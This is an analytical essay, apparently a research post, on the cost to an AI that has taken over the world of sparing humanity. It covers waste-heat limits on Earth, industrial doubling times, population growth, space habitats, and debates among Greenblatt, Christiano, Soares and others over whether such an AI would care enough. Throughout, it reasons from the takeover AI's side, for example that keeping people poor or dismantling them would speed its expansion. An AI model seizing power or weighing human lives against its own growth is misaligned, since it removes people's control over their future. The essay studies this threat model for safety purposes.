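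People also already use nearly all the energy the AI would want for its first factories. Suppose its industry starts with whatever people leave of the world's 19 terawatts (TW) and doubles every year. A decent life for everyone takes about 3 TW more than bare subsistence on sunlit farms. Providing this from the first day would delay the AI by about three months. If the AI waited until its industry had doubled three times, the same 3 TW would delay it by only 11 days (own calculation: the base-2 logarithm of 17.8 TW divided by 14.8 TW, then of 150.8 TW divided by 147.8 TW, times one year). An AI in a hurry would therefore have a reason to keep people poor for its first few years.

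### How much heat the surface can take

Earth can lose the heat from industry only by getting warmer and radiating more. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for small amounts of heat:

ΔT / T₀ ≈ Q / ((1 − A) × S)

Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is Earth's present surface temperature, 288 K, and Q is the waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface. S is the sunlight reaching Earth, 1,360 W per square metre, and A is the fraction that Earth reflects, 30 per cent.

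If industry gave off as much heat as 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, it would release 1.7 × 10¹⁵ W, or 3.3 W per square metre. The formula gives a warming of 1.0 K (own calculation). Making the Sun 1 per cent brighter would warm Earth by only 0.7 K, because the planet would reflect part of the extra light.

Balbi and Lingam say that their formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out changes in the climate, such as the extra heat trapped by water vapour as warmer air holds more of it. If Earth responded to the same 3.3 W per square metre as it does to carbon dioxide, it would eventually warm by about 2.5 K (own calculation, assuming 3 K for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.9 W per square metre). Today's waste heat is 0.04 W per square metre, and the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7. A cap of 1 per cent of sunlight would therefore keep Earth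 habitable, but people would notice the warming.

The power cap is about 90 times what humanity uses today. Once the AI's industry reached it, supplying everyone at the well-being plateau would take about 1 per cent of that power.

Without a cap, even slow growth in energy use would make the planet uninhabitable within centuries. Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 K might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and at about 42 K of warming the planet could start losing its oceans. Energy use would have to double nine times from today's level to reach the first threshold and 12 times to reach the second. At 1 per cent growth a year, this would take about 630 and 850 years. An industry whose energy use doubled every year would get there in nine and 12 years (own calculations).

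Solar panels on the ground add less heat than power stations because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway. A perfectly black panel adds only the 30 per cent of sunlight that Earth would have reflected. If it turned a quarter of the light into electricity, it would add 1.2 W of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with about 3 W for a nuclear power station that wastes two-thirds of its energy (own calculation). But the panels need far more land.

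### How fast an automated economy could grow

How soon the AI would reach the cap depends on how long its industry takes to double in size. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, bases one of its two estimates of this doubling time on American manufacturing. Each year, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own factories and machines, so if all that output became new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Superhuman management might make this two to four times faster.

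The second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of labour a year by working day and night, so it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it because the AI would not have to pay human engineers and managers. Both methods give a first doubling time of about a year or less.

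Growth would then speed up as the AI learned to build robots with less effort. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They use animals to estimate the eventual limit on that rate, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁴ robots, which would use 5 per cent of its sunlight. That much industry would warm the planet by about 6 K (own calculation), so the AI would reach the limit of what people could tolerate well before it reached the limit on robots.

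Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, works out the first stage in more detail in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He uses American government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another, and figures for the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. From these he calculates how fast the economy could double if robots did all the work and all output went into further growth. After allowing for robots, computers, harder mining and construction delays, he gets a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years.

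Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast immediately. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also finds that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Spending heavily on people would slow the AI's expansion, but people would need a smaller share of output each time output doubled.

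Better methods would shorten these times. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and picks older production methods that use more labour and less machinery, which cuts the doubling time to four to eight months. The fourth part designs a power system from thin plastic solar film that lasts only a year. With storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the system takes about ten days to produce as much energy as its materials took to make. Counting the factories and the delays between them, it could double in ten days to a month.

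That figure is for energy alone, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks it quite plausible that advanced chips would hold back the whole expansion, but Binder replies that they are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that his work shows such growth is possible but does little to show how likely it is. This uncertainty matters less for an AI that already holds all power, because nobody could regulate it or refuse it land, though it might still lack the technology or not want to grow.

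Keeping the air clean could slow the first few doublings of the AI's economy. At the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy would double in about 11 months if it burned fossil fuels, 17 if it used nuclear power, and 18 if it used solar panels and batteries. Avoiding fossil fuels would delay the first two doublings by 12 to 16 months (own calculations). But the AI could burn them for those two doublings and warm the climate by less than 0.1 K. If it kept burning them until it reached the heat cap, it would add nearly 2 K (own calculations, from 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year today and 0.45 K of warming per trillion tonnes). An AI that wanted to grow quickly and keep the planet habitable could start with coal and gas, then switch to nuclear or solar power.

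### How long the delay would be

Suppose that the AI stops expanding on the surface when it reaches the 1 per cent cap, and continues in space. If it ignored people, it could go on doubling on Earth until the surface became too hot for its machines. The delay is then

delay ≈ n × (t_space − t_Earth)

where n is the number of doublings the cap rules out on Earth, and the two t's are the doubling times in space and on Earth. The AI still makes all n doublings, but it makes them somewhere that may be slower.

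If the AI would otherwise heat the surface to 100 °C, Earth would radiate 5.6 × 10¹⁷ W. Absorbed sunlight would account for 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of this, leaving 4.4 × 10¹⁷ W for industry. This is about 260 times the cap, or eight doublings, so n is eight (own calculation). Allowing for today's greenhouse effect lowers n to seven. A hotter surface radiates heat much faster, but even if the machines could work at 327 °C, n would rise only to 11.

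An AI that ran on solar panels would give up fewer doublings. Binder's solar film would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ W if it covered all the land on Earth. The heat cap would allow roughly a quarter of that, so the AI would give up only about two doublings on land (own calculation). Even at the cap, its panels would cover a quarter of the land, and people would probably want many of them in deserts or at sea. Reaching n = 8 would require nuclear power or energy beamed down from space.

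| Difference in doubling time | Delay when n = 8 | Share of the affectable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 8 days | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.07 |
| One month | 8 months | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 |
| One year | 8 years | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 24 |

*Own calculations. The last two columns use Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion, or some three galaxies, a year.*

Nobody knows how the two doubling times would compare. A panel in orbit near Earth gets about seven times as much sunlight as one on the ground, day and night. The AI would also need less storage and fewer long power lines, which use most of the energy in Binder's design. If industry grew as fast in space as on Earth, sparing the planet would cause no delay.

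However, the first space factories could easily be slower than factories on Earth, because they would have no air or water for cooling and many of their parts would have to come from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury has five-year rounds of building. If the first space factories were built at that pace while industry on Earth doubled every year or faster, a difference of a year or more would be quite possible at first.

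The formula also leaves out launch capacity. It assumes that the AI has as much industry in space as on Earth when it reaches the cap, but in practice the AI would start with only what its rockets had lifted. Building enough rockets might take a long time, but energy would not be the main obstacle. If the AI spent a tenth of the capped power on launches and a tenth of that went into lifting the cargo, it could send 270 tonnes a second out of Earth's gravity (own calculation, at 63 megajoules per kilogram).

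If the AI started in space with a thousandth of the industry on Earth, it would need ten extra doublings. But it could launch the first factories years before it reached the cap, and an AI that ruined Earth would have to launch factories too. Sparing people would therefore delay the expansion only by the difference between the two cases.

The cap matters less if industry doubles very quickly, because the oceans take time to warm. If industry doubled every ten days, the eight extra doublings would release about 5.5 × 10²³ J, enough to warm the oceans by 0.1 K if the AI spread the heat evenly through all their water. The same growth would warm them by 3.6 K if each doubling took a year (own calculations). A fast-expanding AI might therefore exceed the cap for a few weeks without ruining the planet if it could spread the heat that well and then shut the factories down, but it would be taking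 a large risk with the people it meant to protect.

### What the lost time is worth

Most of this delay would come from letting humans flourish rather than merely survive, because people could survive in sealed shelters while the AI overheated the surface. Building the shelters would also take time, which reduces the difference in delay.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth "livable enough for human survival" would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect far more sudden technological progress, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should expect a delay of hours or days.

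With a month's delay, the AI would lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could eventually reach, or a sixtieth of a billionth (own calculation from Ord's rate). This supports Greenblatt's claim that the loss is well below a billionth. But both men are estimating what it would take for humans to survive, and keeping Earth open and comfortable could delay the AI longer. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth for preserving Earth corresponds to a delay of five years. In the table, the AI would lose more than that only if space industry took most of a year longer to double than industry on Earth.

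A delay of one month over eight doublings means each doubling takes only about four days longer in space than on Earth. That is easy to imagine if industry doubles every few weeks, but if it doubles once a year, growth in space would have to match growth on Earth to within about 1 per cent. Estimates of a month therefore make most sense for an AI that develops very fast manufacturing before it reaches the heat limit. With technology closer to today's, I expect the delay would be years.

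Even the eight-day delay would lose the AI about 7 billion stars (own calculation, at 100 billion stars per galaxy). Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) similarly argues that every second of delay in human expansion into space wastes the energy of countless stars. But it concludes that lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because such a delay loses only a little of the future that extinction would lose entirely.

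Ord's case for waiting to build faster spacecraft applies equally to an AI that wants to fill the universe with something else. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, between 50 and 99 per cent of light speed, each extra 0.1 percentage points brings an average of 8 million more galaxies within reach, whereas launching a year earlier adds about three galaxies (own calculation). The AI could do some of the design work while its space industry grew.

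Security may matter more to the AI than delay. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad for the AI as a five-year delay (own calculation). Free people with workshops and computers would probably be harder to guard than people in shelters, so the AI might consider this small risk a larger loss than the heat cap.

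### When a short delay is expensive

Ord's rate is the right measure for a patient AI, one that values a galaxy in 10 billion years as much as a galaxy now. If an AI instead valued everything 1 per cent less for each year of waiting, it would lose 0.08 per cent of its future's value by waiting a month and nearly 8 per cent by waiting eight years (own calculation). Its loss per year would be 50 million times the patient AI's.

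*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts an AI as impatient if a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of the value it could gain. A discount rate of little more than 0.001 per cent a year would be enough (own calculation). An AI with a rate as high as 1 per cent would care little about distant galaxies and mostly about what it could build in the Solar System over the next century or two, when Earth's land and factories would be among its most useful possessions. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also be less likely to seize power, since much of what it wanted could lose its value before the takeover was complete, and that it would be more willing to make deals with people.

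Competition can make even a patient AI act as though it were impatient. Christiano worries mainly about conflict between powerful AIs. If they all waited a few days, together they would lose almost nothing, but if only one waited, its rivals could take a much larger share. Suppose two AIs start with equal industry and one loses a month of growth by sparing people. If each AI's industry doubles every year, the delayed AI ends up with 49 per cent of the combined total. If it doubles every ten days, the delayed AI ends up with 11 per cent (own calculation).

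A lead could also decide who wins a war. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. Binder points out that a two-year head start gives four times the production if output doubles every year. He is writing about countries, and argues that agreements to hold back would be hard to keep because any country that broke them would soon be far richer.

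A custodian AI would face pressure to keep up with rivals only if its control later broke up or if several AIs took over together. In a reply to Christiano, Soares says he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If several AIs shared control, they could agree on a common limit on waste heat so that none fell behind by sparing people. Each could check the others' factories from orbit, because waste heat shows up as infrared.

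## How much room would growing families need?

A custodian AI that keeps growing could easily support a population that stays at 8.2 billion, but a growing population might be harder to support. If families have more children than are needed to replace the people who die, the population can rise by a steady percentage each year. Over a few thousand years, that growth would take far more resources than making people comfortable.

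### What steady growth leads to

Suppose that everyone uses 2.4 kW, roughly the level above which more energy stops improving lives, and that the population grows by a fraction g each year. The time until people need a total power P is

t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

where P₀ is the power they use at the start: 8.2 billion × 2.4 kW, or about 20 terawatts (TW).

| Limit | People at the limit | Years at 1% growth | Years at 0.1% growth |
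|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's land, with some open country | 85–90 billion | 240 | 2,400 |
| Earth's heat limit (1% of sunlight) | 710 billion | 450 | 4,500 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 1.7 × 10³⁴ | 5,600 | 56,000 |

*Own calculations. The first row gives each person 1,500 to 1,590 square metres, including 1,000 of open country, and uses all land outside Antarctica. The other rows divide each limit by 2.4 kW.*

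At 1 per cent growth the population doubles every 70 years, so people would run short of countryside within a few lifetimes, well before their waste heat became a problem. Slower growth only postpones each limit. At a tenth of the rate, each would take ten times as long to reach.

The last row of the table is impossible, because light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way. Nobody can travel faster than light, so after t years of expansion people could have settled at most a sphere t light years in radius. The volume of that sphere grows as t³, so each year it increases by a fraction 3/t. After 300 years it is growing by 1 per cent a year, and after 3,000 years by only 0.1 per cent. A population growing exponentially keeps the same percentage growth rate, so however much room people have at first, their numbers eventually grow faster than the space they can reach.

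Other stars would not help for long. If people spread at the speed of light and used all the light of every star they reached, a population growing at 1 per cent a year would outgrow the energy supply after about 5,250 years, only 2,200 years later than if everyone had stayed around the Sun (own calculation, assuming one Sun-like star per 250 cubic light years).

This arithmetic describes what an unlimited promise could lead to, but it is a poor way to predict what people will do. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, extrapolated past population growth and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth has slowed a great deal since then and may soon stop.

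### Populations that level off

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from around 30 per cent in the UN's estimate a decade earlier. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that, in the UN's main projection, the population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. At 2.4 kW each, 10.3 billion people would use 25 TW, or 1.5 per cent of the heat limit (own calculation).

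The peak could come sooner. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056. They calculate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, just below the 2.20 needed to keep the population level, but acknowledge that the difference could be a measurement error because it is so small. In the UN's low-birth scenario, the population falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). Wood Mackenzie expected the UN's next revision, due in July 2026, to be less extreme.

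Better living conditions don't seem to make people have larger families. Cohen (2017), in *How Many People Can the Earth Support?*, points out that populations often grow fastest in poor countries with the least food and slowest in rich countries with plenty. If this continued under a custodian AI, helping everyone live well would slow population growth.

However, birth rates today partly reflect pressures that the AI could remove. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies make large families increasingly expensive and make it easier to remain childless. Parents face years of education, demanding careers and high housing costs. If an AI provided homes, tutors and child care, and did most of the work, people might want more children.

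Averages can also hide small groups that keep growing. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a community that grows by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stay level. After about 350 years, the community would be as large as the rest of humanity (own calculation). This would require each new generation to want large families too. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found falling fertility in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, which gives some reason to doubt that they would. Over thousands of years, though, a single community that kept having large families would be enough to outnumber everyone else.

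### If people stopped dying

An AI that cared about people's health might also stop ageing. Two children per couple would then no longer keep the population steady, because the parents would still be alive. But the growth would be linear, because each generation would be the same size as the one before.

Qazinform reports a UN estimate of 132.5 million births in 2026. If births stayed at that number and nobody died, the world's population would grow by its present size, 8.2 billion, every 62 years (own calculation). It would grow about twice as fast at first if the AI restored older people's fertility and every couple now alive had two more children. Each generation would then add 8.2 billion people, for a total of 8.2 × (1 + n) billion after n generations.

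With 30 years between generations, even this faster growth would take about 2,600 years to reach Earth's heat limit. Using the Sun's whole output would take hundreds of trillions of years, and the Sun will die long before that. If every couple had three children, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and people would reach the heat limit in about 250 years. The total would never exceed 16.4 billion if every couple had one child, because each generation would be half the size of the last (own calculations).

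Nobody can prevent every death, and even rare accidents would eventually stop the population's linear growth. If one person in 1,000 died each year and births stayed at 132.5 million a year, the population would level off at 132.5 billion, where deaths would equal births (own calculation). That is less than a fifth of the number that would reach the heat limit, but more than Earth could hold if everyone had a share of open country.

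An AI could therefore let people live almost indefinitely and have children without runaway population growth, as long as couples averaged about two children. If they averaged more, the AI might limit births, though a limit of two per couple would still let nearly everyone raise a family.

### How many people could Earth hold?

In 1964 the British physicist John Fremlin worked out what would happen if the human population kept growing until only heat limited it. He started with three billion people and assumed that the number would double every 37 years. In TIME's account of his article, people first kill off land wildlife, give up meat and farm all the land they can. They then replace ocean life with edible plankton and put mirrors in orbit to warm the poles. When farming is no longer enough, they make food from minerals and waste, including human bodies.

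The population reaches its limit in less than 1,000 years, at 60 million billion people. They live 120 to the square metre in air-conditioned buildings 2,000 storeys high, and the planet's outer surface glows orange-red from their heat. Their movements are rationed because moving produces heat.

Fremlin was only half serious, but the physics is sound. A surface glowing that colour, at about 1,200 K, radiates 118 kW per square metre, so the 120 people on each square metre would have about 1 kW each (own calculation). That is more energy than a decent life requires, though nobody would call life in such crowding decent. Fremlin's total is 85,000 times the 710 billion people that a habitable Earth could support at 2.4 kW each.

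Estimates of how many people Earth can support range from less than one billion to more than a billion billion billion. Cohen counts at least 90 published since 1679, when Antoni van Leeuwenhoek put the maximum at 13.4 billion, and they have spread further apart over time. Cohen concludes that no single number is right, because the answer depends on how people want to live as well as on nature.

A common way to estimate how many people Earth could feed is to divide the most food it could produce by the least that a person needs. Both numbers depend on what people are willing to eat and how they farm. Cohen reports that the world grows enough cereals to feed 10 to 12 billion people, but that people eat only 43 per cent of that grain. Animals eat another 36 per cent, and the rest goes mainly to industry. The same harvest could therefore support many more people, or fewer people who eat more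 meat.

The calculations for a custodian AI show the same spread. If everyone has some open country, Earth's land can hold 85 to 90 billion people. If they live in compact cities surrounded only by solar farms and food factories, it can hold 230 to 270 billion (own calculation, at 500 to 590 square metres each). Cohen thinks people are less likely to face absolute limits than difficult choices between population size, comfort and the environment. Under a custodian AI, parents could still choose whether to have another child, but the AI would decide how much land there was to share.

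### Room in space

The AI could also build homes away from Earth. A 1975 NASA summer study, available online from the National Space Society, designed a settlement for 10,000 people called the Stanford torus. It is a hollow ring 1.8 km across that turns once a minute so that people inside feel their normal weight. Each person has 67 square metres, including 20 for farming.

The structure weighs 150,000 tonnes and the air 44,000 tonnes. Nearly all the rest is radiation shielding, made of 9.9 million tonnes of rock or other material. The total is about 1,000 tonnes per person, or 15 tonnes per square metre (own calculation).

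Larger settlements need much less material per person, because more people share the same shield. The study also considered a cylinder 1.8 km wide for 820,000 people, which would take 98 tonnes per person (own calculation). According to the National Space Society's *View to the Future*, another chapter of the study, settlements with more than 100 square kilometres of land would need no separate shield, because their ground, walls and air would block enough radiation.

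Earth has 1.2 × 10¹⁰ kg of matter for each square metre of surface, about 800,000 times as much as the torus (own calculation). Most of it lies too deep for people to use and helps them mainly by providing gravity, which holds down the air and oceans. A spinning settlement can imitate gravity with much less matter.

The asteroid belt would provide plenty of material. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018) estimated its mass at about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg from its pull on the planets, in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*. An earlier estimate, in *Hidden Mass in the Asteroid Belt*, was about 50% higher.

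| Home | Area per person | Mass per person | People the belt could house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford torus | 67 m² | 1,000 t | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Large cylinder | 67 m² | 98 t | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Large cylinder with open country | 1,500 m² | 2,200 t | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| A planet like Earth, with today's population density | 62,000 m², mostly ocean | 730 billion t | 3.3 million |

*Own calculations from the study's figures and a belt of 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. They assume that the AI can use all of the belt's matter, including for air and water, so the real numbers would be lower.*

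The asteroid belt could house more than 100,000 times the present population, even if each person had 1,500 square metres. *View to the Future* estimates that settlements built from the asteroids could have 3,000 times Earth's area, while testimony on space colonies, also on the National Space Society's website, gives more than 10,000 times. These estimates may agree, because the first may be comparing with Earth's whole surface and the second with only its land. Filling the belt with large cylinders would provide about 3,200 times Earth's whole surface, or 11,000 times its land (own calculation).

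If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, however, people would fill this space in about 1,300 years living in toruses, or 1,500 in large cylinders (own calculation). They would run out of matter long before they ran short of sunlight, since at 2.4 kW each they would use less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The AI could then take material from Mercury or the Sun, but each new source would last only a few more centuries.

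A population that doesn't grow would need very little of the asteroid belt. Building toruses for everyone now alive would take 8.3 × 10¹⁵ kg, which is three to four millionths of the belt's mass and little more than a billionth of Earth's (own calculations). If people could live equally well elsewhere, an AI that wanted Earth's rock and metal would therefore give up far less matter by moving them than by leaving the planet alone.

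### Moving people off Earth

The NASA study assumed that an eighth of a settlement's residents could build another like it in three years. If settlements doubled at that pace, they could have room for everyone on Earth within 56 years. An AI with automated factories might build them much faster, but it would first need a large industry in space. Until then people would still need room on Earth, so the AI would still have to limit its factories there at first.

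Launching people would be easier than housing them. A tenth of the capped power could lift 270 tonnes a second. Allowing one tonne for each person and their share of the spacecraft, the AI could move everyone off Earth in about a year. If Earth's population would otherwise grow by 1 per cent a year, holding it constant would mean launching 82 million people a year, or 225,000 a day, which would use about 1 per cent of that capacity (own calculations).

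### Could people live well there?

Nobody has lived in anything like the Stanford torus, so its designers worked from cities, space stations and guesses. The National Space Society's *Human Needs in Space*, the design study's chapter on living conditions, allows 47 square metres per resident, excluding farmland. That is more than Manhattan's 38 and about half the average for New York City. Ten of the 47 are parks and other public open space.

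Unlike city dwellers, though, residents of the torus couldn't easily leave for the weekend, and their longest view would be 640 metres. The chapter warns that an overly artificial or crowded environment could harm people, and recommends varied spaces, plants, animals and buildings that residents can change. A large cylinder would help more, with views of nearly 11 km. As the table shows, an AI could also give people much more space than NASA planned and still use little of the belt.

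Health seems manageable as long as the settlement spins to provide gravity. Weightless astronauts lost 1 to 2 per cent of their bone mineral a month, and the designers feared that weightlessness might also affect children's development before birth, so they chose nearly normal gravity. Because spinning too fast makes people ill, they limited it to one turn a minute, which requires a ring at least 1.8 km across. The study's medical figures date from the 1970s, and nobody has tested whether children can grow up healthy in such a place.

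Keeping a small ecosystem alive is harder. The summer study called the behaviour of closed ecosystems a critical gap in knowledge. The best-known attempt to fill it was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in Arizona with 1.3 hectares of farmland, forest and other habitats, where eight people lived for two years from 1991. They grew most of their food but went hungry and lost weight. Oxygen fell from 21 per cent of the air to about 14 per cent, because microbes in the rich soil used it up and the concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide that plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen. The managers had to pump in more oxygen. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out.

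A later trial in Beijing was simpler and more successful. In Lunar Palace 1, two crews of four took turns living in a sealed laboratory for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018. They grew selected crops under lamps, and the operators reported recycling about 98 per cent of the materials. People and machines closely controlled the system, which had no self-regulating forest or ocean.

The two trials suggest that a custodian AI could keep people fed and breathing in space if it managed the air and water directly. They give much less reason to think it could provide a wild landscape, or one that would survive if the AI stopped managing it. A superintelligent AI could probably do better than the managers of Biosphere 2, and larger settlements would be more stable, but a forest that needs constant correction is more like a garden than a wilderness.

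People in space would also depend on the AI far more than people on Earth. The torus holds about seven years' supply of oxygen for its residents, and they would be in danger well before it ran out. Earth's air holds enough for 8.2 billion people to breathe for nearly 500,000 years (own calculations, at 0.82 kg per person a day and leaving out other living things). A decade of neglect by the AI could kill everyone in a settlement, while most people on Earth might hardly notice it.

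Some losses would remain even if the machines never failed. A settlement of 10,000 people is very unlikely to be able to make everything it needs, according to *Human Needs in Space*, so it would have to trade with others or rely on the AI. Families might live days of travel apart. People who live by herding, fishing or foraging would lose the places their way of life depends on, and religious people could lose their holy sites. These people might feel exiled even in a spacious home near Mars.

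These objections matter much less for people who choose to go. An AI could keep Earth for those who want to stay, and build settlements for those who want more room or more children. It would need enough matter for each new home, while Earth's population could remain steady. If families stayed near replacement size, the asteroids could supply these homes for as long as the Sun lasts. But if the number of settlers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would fill the asteroid belt in little more than a thousand years.

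## If the extra cost is tiny, would the AI pay it?

An AI with a complete Dyson swarm could keep Earth sunlit and give everyone a good life with less than a billionth of its power. Whether it would do so depends on its goals.

### Why a low price settles nothing

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, the billionaire who won't hand over $77 of his $170 billion, comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Arnault could make about two billion separate $77 purchases, but there are far more than two billion things he could buy. Even if he spent all his money at random, he would be very unlikely to buy any particular one. Yudkowsky has much less money and could still buy a $77 Lego set if he wanted one. Whether either man buys a particular thing depends much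 more on whether he wants it than on how rich he is.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones, which almost nobody keeps at home even though almost anyone could. On this view, an AI would leave people the 800 GW their bodies need only if it preferred that to every other use of that power, which is a much stricter test than whether it could spare the power.

Soares applies the argument to an AI that cares nothing for people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he considers why such an AI wouldn't just mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. He answers that it doesn't have to choose, because it can take the Sun's light, which would freeze the biosphere, and also burn the biosphere for fuel, provided that living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He says from memory, without having checked, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten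 times the energy of a day's sunlight. Even if that were true of the whole planet, a Dyson swarm would collect that much energy in 0.4 milliseconds (own calculation: ten days of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, divided by 3.8 × 10²⁶ W).

Christiano calls this gain a rounding error, but a completely indifferent AI would still take it. Soares adds a reason unrelated to energy, which is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take them apart than to watch them forever.

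These arguments are convincing for an AI with no interest in people. But a custodian AI has decided to keep people alive, so either it cares about something to do with them or it expects a reward, perhaps from aliens who care about them. We can't tell from that decision how much the AI cares, or exactly what it cares about.

### Why a tiny motive might be enough

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, almost any preference about humans would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he points out that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects training to leave an AI with many untidy preferences too, including some about the civilisation that made it. He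 could accept that the chance of it caring a little is as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

Tiny preferences can also work against people. Christiano mentions an AI that slightly dislikes humans, or one that particularly wants to turn Earth into a giant data centre.

He hopes the AI will respect what existing weak agents want, a preference he calls kindness. Someone who merely liked cows might replace them with better-looking ones, while someone kind in this sense would try to find out what the actual cows wanted. He thinks people collectively would spend more than a millionth of their resources on such kindness and sees no good reason to expect a million times less from AIs.

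But humans are the only example he has. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that minds formed under other conditions would have other desires, and that respect for existing agents is a very narrow target to hit by accident. Greenblatt replies that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow. Nesov thinks training on human writing might pass some of it on to AIs, but evidence from today's AIs can't show whether it would last as an AI became vastly more capable.

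In the essay, Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs that seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail because the AIs were impatient, racing each other or negligent. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would have such a motive and act on it. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. Many people could still die in the takeover itself, and overall he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

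He became more pessimistic in the later discussion. He now sees only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive, and he relies more on trade with aliens or distant agents. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large part of humanity from 25 to 35 per cent. In an older thread he had become more optimistic, lowering the chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people from 50 to 20 per cent. These estimates are one careful person's judgements, and they changed a lot without any new measurements.

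Nesov puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, of humanity winning a significant part of the universe at 2 per cent, and of a future warped against people's wishes at 1 per cent. That leaves about 77 per cent for a future in which humanity lives well but never regains power (own calculation). He assumes the AI would have a slight regard for humans, and compares this to how people might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were safe and took almost nothing.

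Nesov also explains why he doesn't expect survivors to live like factory-farmed animals. Those animals suffer because people profit from the process that harms them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to keep them in misery. This is a good argument against deliberate exploitation, but it doesn't explain why the AI would provide more than survival.

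### Two ways of caring

Two simple models clarify the disagreement. Under proportional caring, the AI devotes a fixed share of its resources to humans, no matter how large those resources grow. Under absolute caring, it values human welfare at a fixed amount and weighs that against every other use of the same resources.

If an AI with a Dyson swarm cared about people proportionally and devoted a billionth of its power to them, they would have 380,000 terawatts (TW). Keeping Earth's sunlight would take 170,000 TW of that, leaving more than half. A trillionth would give each person 46 kW, about five times what the average American uses, but the total would be only 0.2 per cent of Earth's sunlight (own calculations). People could live comfortably on that in enclosed habitats, but they would lose the open planet.

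Suppose the AI gave humans a billionth of whatever power it had at the moment. When it could use all the sunlight reaching Earth but nothing beyond, each person would get 0.02 W (own calculation), and everyone would die long before the swarm was finished. Proportional caring therefore protects people only if the AI bases their share on all the resources it will ever have and provides some of that share early, by expanding more slowly.

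If a five-year delay gives up a billionth of the affectable universe, a ten-billionth allows half a year and a trillionth less than two days (own calculation). The gap between Christiano's billionth and his trillionth therefore matters a great deal, because five years might well be enough to keep Earth open and habitable, while two days is less than the month or so of delay that he guesses human survival would take.

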